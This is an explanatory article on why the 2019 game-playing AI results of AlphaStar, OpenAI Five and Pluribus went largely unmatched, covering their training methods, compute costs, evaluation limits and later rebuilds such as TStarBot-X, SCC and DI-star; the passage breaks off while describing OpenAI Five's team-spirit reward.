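# Game-playing AI results that few rivals tried to match: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Pluribus

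## What does it mean for a game result to stay unmatched?

AI researchers have long used games to measure progress because games have fixed rules, clear winners and human experts to play against. Computers beat the leading humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, both games in which players see the whole board. Research groups then moved on to games in which players see only part of what is happening, and in 2019 three systems beat strong professionals at such games.

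AlphaStar, from the London laboratory DeepMind, reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker.

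All three teams announced their results publicly and described their methods in papers. Seven years later, few other teams, and possibly none, have shown the same result in the same game. The results may have been very hard to copy, or perhaps hardly anyone tried. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing roughly how such systems learn, and what would count as copying them.

### How a program learns to play

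In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward for the results, and adjusts its play to make rewarding actions more likely. DeepMind's project summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), traces the approach back to TD-Gammon, a 1992 IBM program that learned backgammon by trial and error. AlphaStar's basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game of StarCraft II takes thousands of actions, so the program has to work out which of them were good from one number at the end. OpenAI made the problem easier for OpenAI Five by adding smaller rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources.

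A learning program also needs opponents, and in self-play these are copies or earlier versions of itself. Pluribus started from random play and improved by learning to beat its earlier strategies. A program that plays only its newest copy can cycle forever without improving. In DeepMind's rock-paper-scissors example, a program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The usual remedy is to keep old versions among the opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

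Imitating human games gives a program a head start. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to predict each action of the human players in 971,000 recorded games. This step alone put it above 84% of ranked players. They argue that the step was needed because trial and error alone explores too little. A program that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them clumsily, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it learns what they are good for. Pluribus used no human games.

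The three systems used very different amounts of compute, the computer processing that goes into training or running a system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so the total is nearly 7 × 10²² operations. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed the core strategy of Pluribus in eight days on a single 64-core server and estimated the cost at about $144.

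Finally, these games have hidden information. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a player of Dota 2 or StarCraft II sees enemy units only near their own. In such games, unlike in chess, the value of a move may depend on how often the player makes it. For example, a poker player who bets only with the best hand soon finds that everyone folds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and then the second player chooses. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an average value of zero, so playing rock every time looks as good as anything else, but an opponent who notices will answer with paper every time.

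### What counts as a match

A game result stays unmatched until another team builds a system that reaches the same strength in the same game, under comparable rules and against comparable opponents.

A second success by the original team does not count as a match, even when it is good evidence that the training method works. After the games against OG, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, with about a fifth of the original compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

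A reproduction is a rebuild of the original method, which may or may not reach the original strength. Rebuilding AlphaStar takes a lot of work because DeepMind did not release its implementation, according to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021). A team that follows the published description on a small budget and produces a decent amateur player has learned something about the method but has not matched the result.

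Whether a later agent matches a result depends as much on the rules it plays under as on its strength. A StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and strategies, and AlphaStar played as and against all three. The same 2021 work describes two follow-ups by other researchers that used less compute and played only mirror games, Terran against Terran or Zerg against Zerg. Even an agent that played its one pairing superbly would be solving a much smaller problem than AlphaStar did.

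Deciding which rules are comparable takes judgment in a real-time game, because a computer can click faster and more precisely than a person. Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is no accepted notion of fairness here. They limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and a camera view like a human's, and had a professional player approve the conditions. DeepMind's two results from 2019 are not directly comparable, because an earlier version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) announced in January, beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 under looser limits.

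The opponents also matter. Recent programs, such as those in *Compiled Agency* and *JEV-Star* (both September 2026), do well against the bots that come with StarCraft II. In *Compiled Agency*, AI coding agents write the programs that play, and the best one from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels, including those at which the bots cheat. *JEV-Star* puts a language model in charge of planning and reports winning both its games against the strongest bot that does not cheat, but notes that two games are too few for a win rate. Neither result matches AlphaStar's, and AlphaStar's own history shows that results against bots are a poor guide to performance on the human ladder. Before any reinforcement learning, its Protoss version beat the built-in Elite bot in 96% of Protoss-against-Protoss games, but its rating on Battle.net, the game's official online service,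 was about 3,600. The final Protoss version was rated 6,275.

Strong human opponents are a better test, but how the games are set up also matters. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an AlphaStar-style rebuild that ran on 144 graphics processors, lost only one of about a dozen games against two invited Grandmasters. This is weaker evidence than AlphaStar's, because the games were arranged against two people. AlphaStar's final version played 90 games under anonymous accounts, 30 for each race, against whichever opponents the official matchmaking system chose.

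Reaching the same strength in a similar game is different from matching the original result. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that tops the human rankings of Generals.io, an online strategy game. The result shows that self-play reinforcement learning still works and that teams still use it, but not whether anyone else can play StarCraft II at AlphaStar's level.

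### What counts as superhuman

A system is superhuman only if it is stronger than the best human players, and AlphaStar's ranking does not show that. Vinyals and colleagues placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The remaining 0.2% is some 180 people, who presumably include the top professionals. The count also leaves out players on other servers. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked with DeepMind on the project, said that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman", and Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

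OpenAI Five's 99.4% sounds similar but is the share of games it won against members of the public who signed up to play it. Berner and colleagues base their claim of superhuman play mainly on its defeat of OG, in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Brown and Sandholm base theirs on Pluribus's profit over 10,000 hands against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

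The Generals.io work sets a more demanding standard. Its agent came first in all ten weekly standings during its deployment and under every rating method the researchers tried. It also beat each of the two strongest humans over many games, 189–67 against one and 32–18 against the other. The AlphaStar evaluation included no similar head-to-head results against the strongest humans.

Playing many games against the same person matters because people learn. Brown and Sandholm remarked in July 2019 that humans had begun to beat the Dota 2 system and the January version of AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system, as they gained experience against them. OpenAI had known that its earlier one-on-one Dota bot would lose to clever strategies, and before it opened OpenAI Five to the public, it said it did not know how far the same was true of the new system. AlphaStar's final version played its ladder games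 against opponents who did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues say that this test does not measure what happens under repeated play.

A rival system can match a result without being superhuman. To match AlphaStar, it has to reach Grandmaster with all three races under similar limits, but it does not have to beat the world champion.

### Why a match might be missing

Suppose nobody has matched a result in this strict sense. There are five possible reasons, and more than one can hold at once.

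A result may stay unmatched because it is too hard, and capable teams try and fail because they lack some piece of know-how. StarCraft had a reputation for being this hard. Before the work of Vinyals and colleagues, no program had come close to the top players in a decade of competitions, and DeepMind found that even self-play against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents.

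A result may stay unmatched because repeating it costs too much. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the price of repeating AlphaStar's training by multiplying 12 agents by 32 chips, 1,056 hours and $8 an hour, which gives $3,244,032. That leaves out tuning and evaluation, and a team that has to find the right settings itself will need more than one run. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) still lists high computing cost as an obstacle. Computing cost cannot explain why Pluribus stayed unmatched, since its training cost only $144.

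A result may also stay unmatched because matching it isn't worth the effort. The second team to beat the world champions at Dota 2 would earn much less attention than the first, and the winners moved on quickly. The Register (2019) reported that the OG games were the last that OpenAI Five would play competitively. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said of his own work, "We're going to close the books on poker now". Both reports concern the winners' plans, so they don't show whether rivals felt the same.

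It may also be impossible to test whether a new system matches an old result. Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, keeps changing the game, and OpenAI had to move its agent to a new version eight days before the agent played OG. A team that starts today faces a different game and different champions, and it can compare its system directly with OpenAI Five only if OpenAI makes the old system available. Ladder tests have problems too. AlphaStar played only people who had opted in to the experiment, and DeepMind ended one round of testing early because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous after 50 games.

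Finally, somebody may have matched a result and kept it secret. This is most plausible in poker, where people play for money and a program that beats professionals is worth more if nobody knows about it. Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main parts of Pluribus but withheld the code because they judged that poker's commercial side made releasing it too risky. A search of the literature cannot rule out a private bot on a gambling site.

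These reasons overlap. Three million dollars is out of reach for most university groups but a small expense for a large technology company, so for such a company "too costly" means "not worth doing". Telling the two reasons apart requires evidence about who tried to match a result and how hard they tried.

### Insights and their shelf life

The reasons a result stays unmatched matter because people might draw conclusions from it about secrecy in AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes computing power, raw data, the trained model itself and general knowledge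 that is already public. AlphaStar's insights therefore include the way DeepMind organised its training opponents and whatever unpublished know-how made the training run work, but not the trained network with its 139 million weights.

An insight's shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage over others. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it can end when other progress supersedes the insight, as when a better training technique replaces it, or when another party discovers the same thing independently. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

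A result that no rival has equalled in seven years looks like a long-lasting lead, since a team that had rediscovered the method or found a better one could have been expected to match the result by now. The inference is more tempting because these three teams published papers. If a lead can last that long after its holders have described their methods, a laboratory that publishes nothing might expect to keep one even longer.

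## How strong was AlphaStar, and who rebuilt it?

AlphaStar ranked above almost everyone on the ladder, StarCraft II's online competition, but one of its developers estimated that dozens of people could still beat it. At least three companies have since built agents with the same basic method, though they left out parts of AlphaStar's training. Those agents also beat strong players, but only in a small part of the game.

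### Imitating human players

DeepMind first trained a neural network to copy people, using recorded games that pair each situation with the action the human player took next. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind paper that repeats this stage, describes an action as a choice of what to do, with which units, at what target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. These choices combine into about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in the Atari games that many researchers use.

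The network gives each possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of the action the human chose. The penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that action. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Mathieu and colleagues compare this to training a language model, which learns to predict the next word in a text.

A network that copies thousands of people tends to average their strategies. DeepMind therefore gave the network an extra input, a summary of the strategy in one human game. According to *TStarBot-X*, the summary contains a 20-step build order, the positions of its items, and a record of which units appeared in the game. Given a different summary, the network plays a different opening. When AlphaStar played people, DeepMind did not tell it which opening to use.

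### Learning from wins and losses

A network that only copies people cannot get much better than they are, so DeepMind then let it play and learn from the results. This stage needs a second network, the value network, which estimates from each position how the game will end. If an action leads to a better position than the value network predicted, training makes that action more likely, and if it leads to a worse one, training makes it less likely. In symbols, training changes the playing network in the direction

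∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and A(s, a) is how much better the action turned out than the value network expected. This helps with the problem that a game has thousands of actions and only one final result, because an action that improves the position can get credit long before the game ends.

AlphaStar's value network received the opponent's information as well as AlphaStar's own, which would be cheating in a real game. DeepMind could allow this because the value network only helps with training and does not choose any actions. By Tencent's count, it held 84 million of AlphaStar's 139 million weights.

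DeepMind ran about 192,000 games at once, so by the time a game reached the training computers, the network that had played it was out of date. The usual solution is to weight each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the old network chose an action 10% of the time and the current network chooses it 5% of the time, the action counts half as much. DeepMind credits part of AlphaStar's success to a new algorithm for learning from such outdated games.

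AlphaStar also kept learning from people during this stage, because trial and error alone explores too little. Training penalised the network for departing too far from its earlier imitation of human play. In some games, it received a reward for following the opening of a particular human game. Tencent's researchers measure how closely two openings match by counting the edits needed to turn one build order into the other.

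### The league

A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each version beats the one before it but the fourth is the same as the first. Training against a mixture of all the old versions, which researchers call fictitious self-play, solves the problem there, because a program that meets all three choices equally often gains nothing by favouring one. StarCraft II is harder because some strategies take longer to learn. Training drops the slow ones before they become any good, and the mixture fills up with the easy ones.

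To see why an uneven mixture is a problem, suppose 90 of 100 old versions play scissors and 10 play paper. A program that always plays rock wins 90% of its games against this mixture, more than it could with any other strategy, so training won't move the program away from it. But anyone who notices can beat the program every time by playing paper.

DeepMind's solution was to train some agents for the purpose of finding such weaknesses. It called the whole group of agents the league, and the league had three kinds of member:

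- Main agents learn to beat everyone. There was one for each race, and these became the final AlphaStar.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents. In the example above, a main exploiter would learn to play paper.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole, meaning strategies that its current members handle badly.

DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of all these agents to the league as opponents. Once many of the copies play paper, a main agent that always plays rock starts to lose, and training pushes it towards a more robust strategy. David Silver, who co-led the project, compared the exploiters to the sparring partners boxers choose to work on particular skills (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*).

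Main agents trained continuously, but exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation network. Tencent's researchers calculate that main exploiters restarted about once a day and league exploiters about every two days. Restarting can help an exploiter find a different attack, but only if it can become dangerous again before its next restart. That requires a strong imitation network and a lot of compute, which became a problem for Tencent.

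Training also required the right mix of opponents. Tencent's main agent, which followed a schedule similar to AlphaStar's, played 25% of its games against itself, 60% against past agents, with difficult opponents chosen more often, and 15% against old main agents that it could no longer beat.

Mathieu and colleagues later measured how much the league and reinforcement learning together added to imitation. They rated several agents on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. The strongest built-in bot that does not cheat had 1,000 points. The best imitation version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind had trained further on top players' games, had 1,545, and the final AlphaStar had 2,968. The exact gap is uncertain because the final version won practically every game in this comparison, but imitation alone would clearly have left AlphaStar far below its final strength.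 The comparison does not separate the league's contribution from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, when it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in test games at DeepMind's laboratory. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and critics objected that the games had been unfair.

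One objection was that the early AlphaStar did not need to move the camera. A human player sees only a small part of the map at a time and has to move the view to control units in different places. The early AlphaStar did not have this limit, so it could manage several fights at once without losing sight of any of them.

The other objection was about speed. DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take, but professionals told Fortune that it still took more meaningful actions per second than a person. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that professionals make more than 300 actions per minute, but many of these have no effect, such as repeated clicks on the same spot. Limiting the total number of actions therefore doesn't make the contest equal if the computer wastes fewer of them.

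DeepMind changed both rules for the final version. AlphaStar had to use a camera, and moving it counted towards the limit of 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute. The game's own counter could show up to 792 actions per minute at that limit, because one AlphaStar action can select units, give them an order and choose a target, which the game may record as three actions.

According to Tencent, the final Zerg version of AlphaStar averaged 259 actions per minute, of which 211 were effective, and peaked at 1,192. Its average is lower than a professional's, but 81% of its actions were effective. Tencent's researchers think this share is high because of how such agents issue commands. A person selects units and then gives the order, while AlphaStar does both in one step, which they call a superhuman ability. When they made an early version of their own agent select units and give orders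 separately, only about 50% of its actions were effective.

The final rules therefore removed the most obvious advantages but probably not all of them. Any remaining advantage matters for rebuilds, because a rival agent with looser limits than AlphaStar's has an easier task.

### The anonymous games on the European ladder

DeepMind invited players on the European server to take part in its anonymous test in July 2019. After 27 days of training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players.

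Players discovered AlphaStar's accounts after 50 games. They noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, then watched the recordings and saw actions that would be extremely hard for a person. DeepMind then started to switch accounts regularly and used other tricks to keep AlphaStar hidden.

After 44 days of training, the final version won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking players, or 68%. With so few games, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and larger for each race, with 30 games apiece. The ladder normally pairs players with similar ratings, so a player with a settled rating wins about half the time. AlphaStar's rating may therefore still have been rising when the test ended.

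AlphaStar earned a Grandmaster rating for each race. Scientific American puts it in the top 0.15% of the server's players, slightly above DeepMind's own figure of the top 0.2%. Both figures are strong evidence of AlphaStar's level because it played many opponents who had not prepared for it.

### Why "superhuman" is the wrong word

AlphaStar was probably not superhuman at StarCraft II. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with Silver, told reporters that probably between 50 and 100 players worldwide could still beat it. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, went further than the evidence when he told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to "essentially be superhuman" at the game so soon. DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete, although it had not shown that AlphaStar could beat the world's best player, as its earlier program had done at Go.

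Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest AI for any StarCraft game so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

Tencent's researchers found a pattern that fits this criticism when they counted the units that AlphaStar's Zerg version built in recorded games against people. Against other Zerg players, the only fighting or support units it built were Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. A player who knew this could prepare for it. Still, a narrow strategy is not necessarily weak, and the researchers warn that the pattern may partly reflect AlphaStar's training conditions.

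### What it would cost to train AlphaStar again

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* estimates the cost of one AlphaStar training run at $3,244,032, based on DeepMind's description of the league. The league's 12 agents were three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each trained on 32 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, for 44 days, which adds up to 405,504 TPU-hours at $8 each.

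The $8 price is for a unit of eight processor cores, so the estimate would be too high if DeepMind's 32 TPUs were smaller units. Tencent's researchers count 3,072 cores in the whole league, or 384 units of eight. That matches both 12 times 32 and the number Kahn reports, so the estimate prices the TPUs correctly.

The cost estimate leaves out tuning, evaluation and the CPUs that ran the StarCraft II games. Tencent's researchers estimated that the games used 50,400 CPU cores, which comes to 53 million core-hours over 44 days. Each cent per core-hour would therefore add about $530,000 to the cost.

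Salaries are missing too. DeepMind lists 42 people on the AlphaStar team, so one month of the team's work is three and a half person-years. A rival might need fewer people because it can start from DeepMind's published description, but it would have to work out what the description leaves out.

But the estimate uses the price Google charged outside customers, and a company with its own data centres would pay less. Three million dollars is therefore a reasonable figure for one successful run at public prices, though a project that starts from nothing costs more.

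### Tencent's TStarBot-X

Rivals tried to match AlphaStar at StarCraft II. Three Chinese companies, Tencent, inspir.ai and SenseTime, each trained agents with imitation and reinforcement learning and tested them against strong human players. But the agents they described or released did not cover the full game.

Tencent's attempt is the best documented. Its researchers published TStarBot-X in 2020, about a year after DeepMind's paper, together with the code and the trained agent. Their comparison with AlphaStar shows how much smaller the project was:

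| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Races | All three, against all three | Zerg against Zerg |
| Maps | Four | One |
| Camera limit | Yes, in the final version | No |
| Recorded human games | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| Size of the networks | 139 million weights | 20 million weights |
| AI processors | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 graphics processors |
| Ordinary processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Games running at once | 192,000 | 6,720 |
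| Training time | 44 days | 57 days |
| Actions per minute, average and peak | 259 and 1,192 (Zerg) | 232 and 609 |

The graphics processors worked through training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, and the system generated new data at about a seventy-third.

The researchers first copied AlphaStar's league on this smaller scale, with one main agent and four exploiters, but it failed. The agents improved, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The league produced few other strategies for it to learn from.

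The exploiters were the main problem. Each would have needed more than ten days of training before its restart to match the number of steps used in AlphaStar's league. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. Tencent's imitation network was also weaker. DeepMind's reached Diamond, while Tencent's struggled against players in Platinum, the league below, so an exploiter reset to it had to improve more.

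The researchers made several changes:

- They prepared six versions of the imitation network, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these instead of from the general version.
- They let some exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that was winning between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting again.
- They wrote a few rules for the main agent to learn from, such as building defences against aircraft after seeing enemy aircraft.
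- Late in training, they kept the main agent close to its own recent version in the first four minutes of a game, because staying close to the weak imitation network was holding it back.

They tested these changes in week-long runs that used all their hardware. The varied exploiters produced a clearly stronger main agent than the small copy of AlphaStar's league did. The written rules helped a little, and the last change helped a lot. The full training run then lasted 57 days and produced 583 agents, which played about 25.7 million games.

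TStarBot-X did well, but its strength is hard to judge. It won all 24 games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, but both specialised in other races and had to play Zerg. It then won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmasters who regularly played Zerg. One of them, who ranked in the top 50 on a regional ladder, won one game of five and said that the agent was bad at doing several things at once. The agent also played these games with a delay of 179 milliseconds because the players connected remotely.

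By the strict definition, TStarBot-X did not match AlphaStar. It played only one of StarCraft II's nine pairings of player and opponent race, on one map and without a camera limit. Its researchers say they cannot place it in an official league because they had no access to the ladder without permission from Blizzard, the game's publisher.

TStarBot-X was a serious attempt at a smaller problem, though. AlphaStar had to learn nine race pairings on four maps, or 36 combinations, while TStarBot-X learned one. AlphaStar processed training data about 30 times as fast, so the two had about the same amount of training per combination. This comparison is rough because practice on one map or against one race also helps with others. But it suggests that, even with Tencent's improvements, a team that wanted to play all three races at the same level might still have needed a training budget of the same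 order as DeepMind's.

The failed copy is also evidence that rebuilding AlphaStar at a smaller scale took know-how beyond DeepMind's published method. Within about a year, Tencent found new ideas that worked, so a capable team could acquire the missing knowledge.

### inspir.ai's SCC and SenseTime's DI-star

inspir.ai's agent, StarCraft Commander or SCC, appeared as a preprint in December 2020. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, describe AlphaStar's compute as a big obstacle to further research and say that SCC needed about a tenth as much. It beat Grandmasters in test matches and professional players at a live event.

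These opponents were at least as strong as those Tencent's agent faced, and a public event is harder to set up in the developers' favour than a private test. But according to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, SCC played only Terran against Terran, which alone means its result did not match AlphaStar's. Professionals who first meet an agent at an event also have little chance to find its weaknesses.

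Tencent's researchers describe an agent that appears to be SCC, a Terran player that won some matches against professionals in an exhibition. They say that it used three main agents and a modified network, but that many details of its training remained unclear, so even a direct competitor could not easily check how it worked at the time. SCC is therefore limited evidence about the method, but it does show that a company outside DeepMind built an agent that could beat professionals.

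SenseTime's agent, DI-star, came next. RepositoryStats' *opendilab / DI-star* dates its code repository to July 2021. SenseTime said that DI-star matched top professional players in multiple games, and quoted Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese champion, as saying that it was comparable to professionals after only five weeks of training. Zhou works for SenseTime, so both claims come from the company that built the agent.

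According to the project's own description, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the first trained agents it released play only Zerg against Zerg, and stronger ones were still in progress. The description also mentions games against Harstem, a professional player and YouTuber. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab* puts the agent trained by imitation at Diamond and those trained with reinforcement learning at Master or Grandmaster. Several of these agents specialise, for example in Mutalisks, a flying unit, or in an early rush.

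None of this makes DI-star equal to AlphaStar. Like TStarBot-X, it covers only one pairing, and the evidence for its strength is weaker because it has no long series of results against independent players. But it is easier to test than AlphaStar because SenseTime released the agents and the training code. Anyone with the game and a suitable computer can play against them.

The three projects show that teams outside DeepMind could learn AlphaStar's method and use it to build strong agents. Each project covered only one pairing, so it is unclear whether any of the teams could have handled the full game with more money.

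### DeepMind's own return to the game

DeepMind also returned to StarCraft II. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues studied how well an agent can play if it learns only from recorded human games and never practises. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, matters for tasks in which practice is expensive or dangerous.

The researchers used about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22% of the ladder. One agent had to learn all three races and ten maps, which is harder than training a separate network for each race, as DeepMind had done in 2019. The rules barred the agent from collecting new games to learn from, but the researchers could still run it to see how well it played.

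Mathieu and colleagues' best agent combined imitation with a search through possible moves during the game. It reached an Elo rating of 1,578, about 1,390 points below the final AlphaStar. Taken literally, that gap means it would win about one game in 3,000 against AlphaStar, although they warn that the two ratings are not directly comparable. They attribute the gap to AlphaStar's online learning, which used several orders of magnitude more compute.

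This project cannot count as matching AlphaStar, because the same laboratory ran it and it deliberately left out practice. But it did improve on DeepMind's earlier work. The new imitation agent scored 1,380, compared with 1,171 for the 2019 version that also played all races. Mathieu and colleagues attribute the difference to better tuning, so the 2019 imitation stage could have performed better with different settings.

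Second, DeepMind released code for the network, the data processing and an imitation agent, so a rival in 2023 could start from much better material than Tencent had in 2020. But the release did not include AlphaStar's trained final networks, and a team would still have had to build and pay for the league.

Many standard methods did no better than plain imitation in these tests. Four methods that estimate the value of each action won about 83–84% of their games against the built-in bot, roughly the same as the basic imitation agent. Q-learning agents, which also estimate action values, did not win any games, and several well-known improvements to Q-learning did not help. This supports the view that StarCraft II was hard for reasons other than cost, since even a team with DeepMind's experience could pick a reasonable method and gain nothing over imitation.

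### Small-budget projects

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Wrocław, trained a Protoss agent on one computer with a single graphics processor. The whole process took about ten days and used around 18,000 recorded games on one map. The agent played against all three races, a wider range than the three companies' released or published agents covered. But its opponents were the game's own bots, and according to the thesis it was far behind the large projects.

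*On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* (2022) extracted common action sequences from expert games and had the agent choose among them, which cut the number of choices by an order of magnitude. It also trained the agent against easy opponents before moving to harder ones. These simplifications make the game more practical to study, but an agent that depends on them is solving an easier problem than AlphaStar did.

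Another group replaced StarCraft II with a much simpler strategy game. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) wrote that AlphaStar and even the cheaper attempts to follow it were beyond most researchers' budgets. Their best agent took about 60 hours to train on one machine and, on a single map, beat every competition bot they tested.

None of these small projects was a serious attempt to equal AlphaStar, and their developers did not present them as one. Counting them as failures would make the game look harder than it is. They had no realistic chance of reaching Grandmaster, so their results are weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do.

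### Later candidates

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers used StarCraft II to study language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, has language models adjust an agent's play during a game. The 2026 projects *Compiled Agency* and *JEV-Star* report results against built-in bots, and such results cannot establish Grandmaster strength.

ROA-Star, a 2023 system that also uses league training, is the candidate most worth checking. Whether it matches AlphaStar depends on which races it played, under what limits and against which opponents. TStarBot-X, SCC and DI-star each covered fewer races than AlphaStar, so a rebuild that played all three races under AlphaStar's limits would go further than any of them.

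## What did OpenAI Five achieve in Dota 2, and did anyone repeat it?

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, in a version of the game that left out most of the heroes. Within three months, OpenAI repeated the result with about a fifth of the compute. Researchers at Tencent built a system that beat professionals just as clearly, but in Honor of Kings, a different game of the same type.

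### The game

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Both sides have a steady stream of creeps, weak units that no player controls. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes and begins with a draft, in which the teams choose their heroes. The draft matters because some heroes work well together and others are good against particular opponents.

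OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which gave it about 20,000 decisions per game. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 80 moves in chess. At each decision the system received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. The numbers came from the game's interface for bots and contained only information that a human player could also find. A human has to click through the map and menus to find it, while OpenAI Five received it all at once.

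### One network for each hero

Five copies of the same neural network each played one of the team's five heroes. Most of the network, 84% of its 159 million weights, was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a summary of its past inputs from one step to the next. A Dota 2 player needs such a memory because enemy heroes keep disappearing from view. All five copies had the same weights, but each kept its own memory and received an extra input identifying the hero it controlled.

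Hand-written rules, rather than the network, bought items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and steered the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Berner and colleagues thought the system could have become stronger without these rules, but it was beating professionals before they had tried removing them.

### Learning from 45,000 years of play

OpenAI Five learned on the same principle as AlphaStar in its second stage. Its algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limits how much the network can change in response to one batch of games. Training maximises

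E[min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)]

where A is how much better an action turned out than expected, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the network chose an attack 10% of the time and the attack worked well. Raising its probability increases the result until it reaches 12%, and after that the same games give no reason to raise it further. A few lucky fights therefore cannot change the whole strategy.

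PPO was already public, but the scale of the training was unusual. At its peak, training used 1,536 GPUs (graphics processors) to calculate updates, each from nearly three million time steps, and as many as 172,800 ordinary processors to run the games. According to OpenAI, the system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. The company had expected to need new ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. It found that it mainly needed more computing power, and that most of the research went into making such a large system work.

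The network started from random play and learned without human games. The only human data was a record of which items people usually buy for each hero, which OpenAI used to vary the purchases during training. The network played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. Each old version had a score that fell whenever the current network beat it, and versions with high scores came up more often.

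OpenAI also randomly varied heroes' health, speed and other properties during training, a method it had learned from its earlier one-on-one bot. In March 2017 that bot could beat other bots but struggled against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI varied the training conditions (OpenAI, 2018).

### Rewards during the game

During training, OpenAI gave each hero on the winning team 5 points. Smaller rewards included 2.25 points for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and a hero that died lost 1 point. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward so that nothing could be good for both sides. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so an outer tower was worth about half a point after half an hour. Without this reduction, heroes would have collected most of their points late in the game, when they are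 stronger.

Rewarding each hero separately can make it selfish, while rewarding only the team makes it hard to tell who did something useful. OpenAI therefore mixed the two, with a setting called team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

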